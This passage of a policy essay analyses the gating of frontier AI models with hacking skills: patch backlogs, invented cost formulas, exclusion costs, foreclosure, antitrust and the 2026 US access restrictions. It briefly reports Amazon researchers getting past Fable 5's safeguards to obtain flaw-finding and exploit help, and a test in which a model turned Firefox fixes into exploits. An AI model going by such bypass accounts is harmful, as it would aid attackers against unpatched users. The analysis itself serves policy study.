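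Maintainers fixed flaws far more slowly than the model found them. Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the flaws the model had already flagged to be genuine and of high or critical severity. If maintainers fixed the first 75 in the six weeks after Glasswing began, then by a rough calculation they would have had to work almost 20 times as fast to finish the rest by 17 September. They had probably sped up by then, since the 90-day period for everything reported by 22 May ended in August. But for flaws reported after about 19 June, GLM-5.3 was available before the 90 days were over.

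Companies fix their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, which uses an ordinary public model to look for flaws, patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer to read a report. A few months of exclusive access may therefore be plenty of time for a bank to fix software it maintains itself, but not nearly enough for two weekend volunteers to fix a software library the bank depends on.

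A gate also has to delay misuse long enough for users to install fixes, not just for developers to write them. Firefox's developers publish changes to its source code before most users receive the new version, and an attacker can study a change to work out which flaw it repairs. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 published fixes that had not yet reached users, and the model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. One of them was a website that could take files from a visitor's computer. An attacker would still have to lure people to the site, as Lambert points out. But if turning a fix into an exploit is that cheap, each fix briefly increases the danger to everyone who has not installed it.

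### Counting what a delay prevents

A simple formula brings these pieces together:

misuse prevented = attempts per month × share blocked × months × share with no good substitute

Suppose attackers would make ten attempts a month to misuse a model, the gate blocks 80 per cent of them, and an equivalent model without a gate appears after six months. The gate then blocks 48 of 60 attempts. But if 60 per cent of the people it blocks have a good substitute, such as another company's model or a skilled accomplice, about 29 of those 48 attempts go ahead anyway, and the gate prevents only about 19 over the six months. These numbers are invented, and the next table shows how the result changes with them.

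| Months | Share blocked | Share with a good substitute | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 60% | 19 |
| 6 | 95% | 60% | 23 |
| 6 | 80% | 30% | 34 |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 13 |
| 12 | 80% | 60% | 38 |

Raising the share blocked from 80 to 95 per cent would be a major achievement for a developer, but here it prevents only about four more attacks. Halving the share of attackers with a substitute prevents 14 more, but a single developer has little control over that share, which depends mainly on what other developers gate and which models they release openly.

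The 19 attackers can also try again in the seventh month with the open-weight model, so the gate may only have postponed their attacks. If defenders have by then fixed half of the flaws the attackers would have used, nine or ten of the postponed attacks fail permanently. If they have fixed 14 per cent, the share that maintainers had reached by May, fewer than three do.

Counting attacks also treats them as equally harmful. If 59 of the 60 attempts would do $100,000 of damage each and one would do $1 billion, the gate's benefit depends almost entirely on whether it stops that one. Skilled and well-funded attackers are the most likely to get through the checks, and to have a substitute if they don't. The 19 attacks the gate prevents are therefore probably among the less damaging ones, and the gate could prevent a much smaller share of the harm than of the attacks.

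The formula also assumes that attackers work separately, which is reasonable for a gang that needs the model every day but not for people who want the same exploit. In the example, 12 of the 60 attempts get past the gate, and any one of the attackers who got through could give the exploit to everyone the gate blocked.

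## What does exclusion cost, and who should decide who is shut out?

A gate also stops people who would have done no harm. Because the capability is non-rival, serving one more person takes the developer only some computing time, so most of the benefit that an excluded person would have gained is a net loss. The table shows an invented case with 100,000 people in each group and a computing cost of $20 per person per year.

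| Group | Value of a year's access, per person | Net gain if the whole group joins |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff at banks | $1,000 | $98 million |
| Small software firms | $600 | $58 million |
| Independent researchers | $300 | $28 million |
| Students | $100 | $8 million |
| Hobbyists | $30 | $1 million |

At a price of $20, everyone joins and the total gain is $193 million. But a developer with no close competitor earns the most by charging $600. The first two groups then join and pay $116 million more than their computing costs. The other three stay out, and the $37 million they would have gained is lost.

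The developer can reply that fees pay for training, as Minasian argued in the dispute over subscription television. If training costs $100 million, a price of $20 pays for none of it, and a price of $300, low enough for the researchers, raises only $84 million. A developer that had to charge $300 would not build the model, and everyone would lose more than the $37 million. Discounts can recover most of the loss. If researchers pay $300 and students $100 while everyone else pays $600, only the hobbyists stay out, but the developer has to check who is really a student.

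This reply supports charging fees but not refusing access. A developer that turns away a researcher willing to pay $300 gives up $280 that could have gone towards training. Refusal is justified only if the expected external harm from this researcher exceeds $280 plus the value of the research to other people.

### What checks cost the people who pass them

An identity check wrongly refuses some applicants, and it also reduces the privacy of everyone who passes, because it creates a record that ties a real name to every question the person asks. If a face scan leaks, the person can't change it the way they could change a password. If a million users would each pay $5 a year to stay anonymous, the check costs them $5 million a year, even if nobody ever abuses the records. A journalist investigating a spyware company, or a dissident whose government might demand the records, may decide not to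 apply at all, and a count of refusals would miss them.

Monitoring has a similar drawback. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study and fix jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

The most permissive cybersecurity tiers are mostly open only to organisations, which often excludes independent researchers. Someone who finds flaws in hospital software in the evenings may have no registered company or client references. If that person can't get access, the hospital's patients lose as well. Developers also choose who may study their strongest models, so they could exclude their sharpest critics, even unintentionally.

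In poorer countries, price alone excludes many people. A $100 monthly subscription takes a fifth of the pay of a programmer who earns $500 a month, and 1 per cent of the pay of one who earns $10,000. The first programmer might get just as much use out of the model.

A developer may also skip a whole country because serving it would lose money. If complying with local law and learning to check local documents costs $2 million a year, 1,000 likely customers who bring in $500 each would cover only a quarter of that. People there still benefit when Project Glasswing's partners repair software used worldwide, but those partners are unlikely to check the software behind the country's own tax system.

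### When keeping people out is good business

A developer can also gain from excluding others, which makes its reasons harder to trust. *The Inference Bottleneck* analyses a company that sells access to its model and also competes with the customers who buy it. If such a company uses its control of the supply to hold back those customers, economists call this vertical foreclosure.

Suppose a developer has its own coding assistant and also sells rival assistants access to its model. The rivals have 600 users, and the developer earns $20 a month in access fees for each one. It would earn $100 a month from each user if they used its own assistant instead. If it gives the rivals a worse model, 300 users switch to its assistant and 100 leave for products built on another company's model. The developer gains $24,000 a month from the first group and loses $2,000 from the second. But if the rivals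 can easily move to an equally good model, they keep all 600 users and the developer loses $12,000 a month.

In the paper's model, a developer has more incentive to discriminate when it profits more from its own product and when the quality of the AI matters more. Higher access fees reduce that incentive, as does rivals' greater readiness to leave.

The paper adds two measures for cases in which a developer withholds its best model altogether. One is the capability gap:

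τ = (best model's score − public model's score) / best model's score

If the best model scores 80 on a test and the public one scores 56, τ is 0.3. The other measure, κ, is the share of paying customers who cannot use the best model. For Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, the paper puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ at 0.95. Their product is about 0.24 to 0.38, which is above the 0.2 threshold at which the paper proposes that regulators ask questions.

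It predicts that the developer gains more from foreclosure as either measure rises, provided the other is above zero. In tests, the models available to partners should form one cluster and those available to other customers a second. This gap should last longer than differences in speed or reliability, because the developer can withhold its best model for as long as it likes.

The paper presents its numbers as illustrations, and some of them are inconsistent. It counts about 12 launch partners for Anthropic, which had more than 300,000 business customers, so κ should be above 0.999. Correcting κ barely changes the product of the two measures. The discrepancy is larger in the paper's estimate of how much worse a service Google would give its rivals. The paper puts this at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its formula gives at most about 0.05 with the values it lists for Google. The paper's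 reasoning about incentives is more useful than its estimates.

The record since then is mixed. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, but its safeguards blocked the advanced hacking skills, so partners kept their advantage over ordinary customers in cybersecurity. Anthropic's lead over its rivals was much shorter-lived, since GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within a month. The paper's model has only one supplier, so it fits best when one company is far ahead.

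The paper also allows for restrictions that protect outsiders. It would presume a restriction legitimate if the developer publishes its reasons, admits everyone with a comparable need (including competitors), and publishes the conditions for a wider release. It judged that Glasswing met all three requirements in April, partly because Google and Microsoft were members. That seems generous on whether everyone with a comparable need was admitted, since Anthropic later said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools.

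### Will access narrow abroad?

Users outside the United States also face the risk that a company or government will cut them off. Anton Leicht's essay *Cut Off*, written before the restrictions of June 2026, argues that access to the best models will soon be scarce and selective. One reason is security, since developers will hold back dangerous models and their defences against distillation will burden ordinary foreign customers too. Leicht thinks these defences are unavoidable, because a developer can't recover the cost of a model that someone copies within six months.

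Leicht also expects a shortage of computing and calls access to a frontier model a zero-sum game. That is true of computing time when the chips are busy, but not of the model's capability. In Leicht's view, falling prices don't solve the problem, because by the time this year's best model becomes cheap next year, a better and more expensive one exists. The US government may then reserve scarce computing for American firms or use access as leverage in trade disputes.

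Some later events fit this forecast. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the White House was restricting European governments' access to frontier models, just after several of them had joined an American-led pact on AI supply chains. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House asked the two companies in September to hold new models back from British government testers until US systems were secure.

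The best reply is that foreigners have so far been delayed rather than permanently cut off. By early December the British testers had published results for OpenAI's two newest models. Open-weight substitutes follow within months, and developers want to sell to foreign customers. Leicht partly agrees and expects each model to reach nearly everyone within a few months, though often with too little computing power or only through restricted products. The disagreement is mostly about how much those months matter. A school can wait to have worksheets translated, but a bank may not be able to wait if its attackers already have the newest model.

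As one remedy, Leicht suggests that US allies offer cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. If an American company broke the deal, the ally could cut off the power, so the company would have a strong reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. This could work for Norway, but a country that can't power its own hospitals has little energy to offer.

### Why developers get it wrong on their own

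A developer acting alone may gate too little, because one lax supplier can undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and gating would cost each $10 million in sales. It would prevent $100 million of harm only if both did it, because attackers refused by one would go to the other.

If lawsuits and bad publicity make each developer bear 5 per cent of the harm, gating saves a developer at most $5 million and costs it $10 million, so neither gates. If each bears 20 per cent, gating is worthwhile for a developer that expects the other to gate too. But if the other stays open, gating still costs $10 million and prevents no harm. Making developers liable for more of the harm therefore helps, but each also needs some assurance that the others will gate.

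Competition also pushes developers to admit more people. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use, because it was short of computing capacity. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made that plan unworkable. From 20 July, Anthropic let customers with its more expensive subscriptions use Fable 5 for up to half of their usage limit. This was good for customers, but the competitive pressure would have been much the same if the model had been dangerous.

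A developer can also restrict access too much, because exclusive access can sell for more. A hedge fund might pay $1 million a year for a model that its competitors also have, and $50 million to be the only fund with it. If there are 20 such funds, the developer earns $50 million by admitting one of them and only $20 million by admitting them all. Fear of blame also encourages developers to restrict access, because the news covers attacks carried out with their models but usually not the flaws that refused researchers would have found.

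### What competitors may agree on

Developers could solve the lax-supplier problem by agreeing on common rules, but antitrust law limits such agreements. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Each developer may refuse a customer for its own reasons, but if several agree to refuse the same customer, that can look like a boycott. An agreement to delay their models can look like a plan to restrict supply.

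Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the US Supreme Court that it banned competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the defence, holding that companies can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Companies can also use safety standards to shut out rivals. In 1988 the Court refused to shield makers of steel conduit, the pipe that holds electrical wires, from antitrust liability after they packed a standards meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical safety code.

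Developers are on safer ground if they share technical findings and then decide separately what to do. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it would score each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond what other tools already allow
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
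- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily people can find out about it

A trick that works on the first try, opens up many kinds of attack and is already on a public forum would score high on the last three criteria, but it would still score low on the first if a free model can do the same things. Such a scale can help companies agree on how serious a leak is, but not on whom to admit, and a developer faces no penalty for ignoring it. A government can set binding rules for every company in its territory without needing competitors to make a deal.

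### The US restrictions of 2026

The United States began with a voluntary scheme. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a framework for models with advanced hacking skills and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

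Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* soon pointed out that the criteria for choosing partners had not yet been written. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that companies might in practice come to feel obliged to take part.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to 9to5Mac. It had no reliable way to check nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the order as the first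 known US use of export controls of this kind.

The shutdown shows a drawback of protecting privacy. Anthropic did not hold a passport record for every user, so it had to exclude all of them instead of only the people the order covered.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in some software and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could spot the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

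Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but an outside expert reached a similar conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Stamos said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the government's action had a factual basis.

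A short pause might still have made sense while officials checked the report. If ten million users each lose $1 a day, a week without Fable 5 costs $70 million. That is less than the $100 million expected loss from a 1 per cent chance that the jailbreak would allow $10 billion of damage. But once tests showed that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, keeping the model offline prevented almost no damage.

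On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, at the government's request. The Trump administration had approved each of them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts it more mildly, saying that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. The difference matters because a government that can remove names from a list has more power than one that only receives it. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, since it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

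The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, so the version with fewer safeguards came back before the one built for the public. This order can make sense, because a dangerous model limited to a short list of vetted users can be safer than a milder one open to everyone. But Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to how officials were choosing the users: "No law. No process. No oversight."

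The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so honest users still faced disruption after the dispute ended. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to a report cited by the Center for American Progress, a US think tank.

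### The trusted partner list

Whether the government was now choosing customers remained in dispute. In mid-July, two unnamed sources told CNBC that it was dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that it did not approve companies' AI releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) wrote that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. The official's denial doesn't quite contradict these claims, because a government can let a company set its release date and still decide who gets early access.

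The administration finished its framework in August but showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that outsiders could not tell who the trusted partners would be or whether they might include foreign governments. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, a place on the list was one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

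Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that it helps the big companies, which have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A start-up can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen. A coalition from the left and right called on the administration to publish the framework.

### Who should hold the list?

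Decisions about access affect people who have no say in them, both the users who are refused and the people an attacker might harm. Developers answer mainly to their customers and investors, and industry groups answer to their members. There is good reason for governments to set the terms of access, because they answer to voters, who include many of the refused users and potential victims, and because they can force lax suppliers to comply.

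It is a weaker reason to let officials pick the members. Before June, the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued. Without published criteria, outsiders could not rule out that the export controls were a punishment, though the dispute doesn't show that they were.

The three conditions that *The Inference Bottleneck* sets for developers would work for a government too. The White House gave a general reason for its list, but by mid-September it had not made public who qualified or what would end a restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted a more predictable system. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process, and Anthropic asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases under clear and fair rules.

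Such a law could set the criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal. Developers would still have to do most of the checking, because they see what users ask for. Outside testers could apply under real identities as well as false ones, to measure how often a developer refuses people it should admit.

Congress had not passed such a law by early December. The proposals described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mainly concern testing models before release, which affects when people get a model more than who gets it. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

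A law would also have to deal with models without gated access. The administration's plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models from review, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The exemption would spare small developers the burden of review, and reviewing American releases could not recall Chinese weights that are already public. But the exemption could leave a hospital waiting for approval to use a hosted model while an attacker downloads an open one that is nearly as good.
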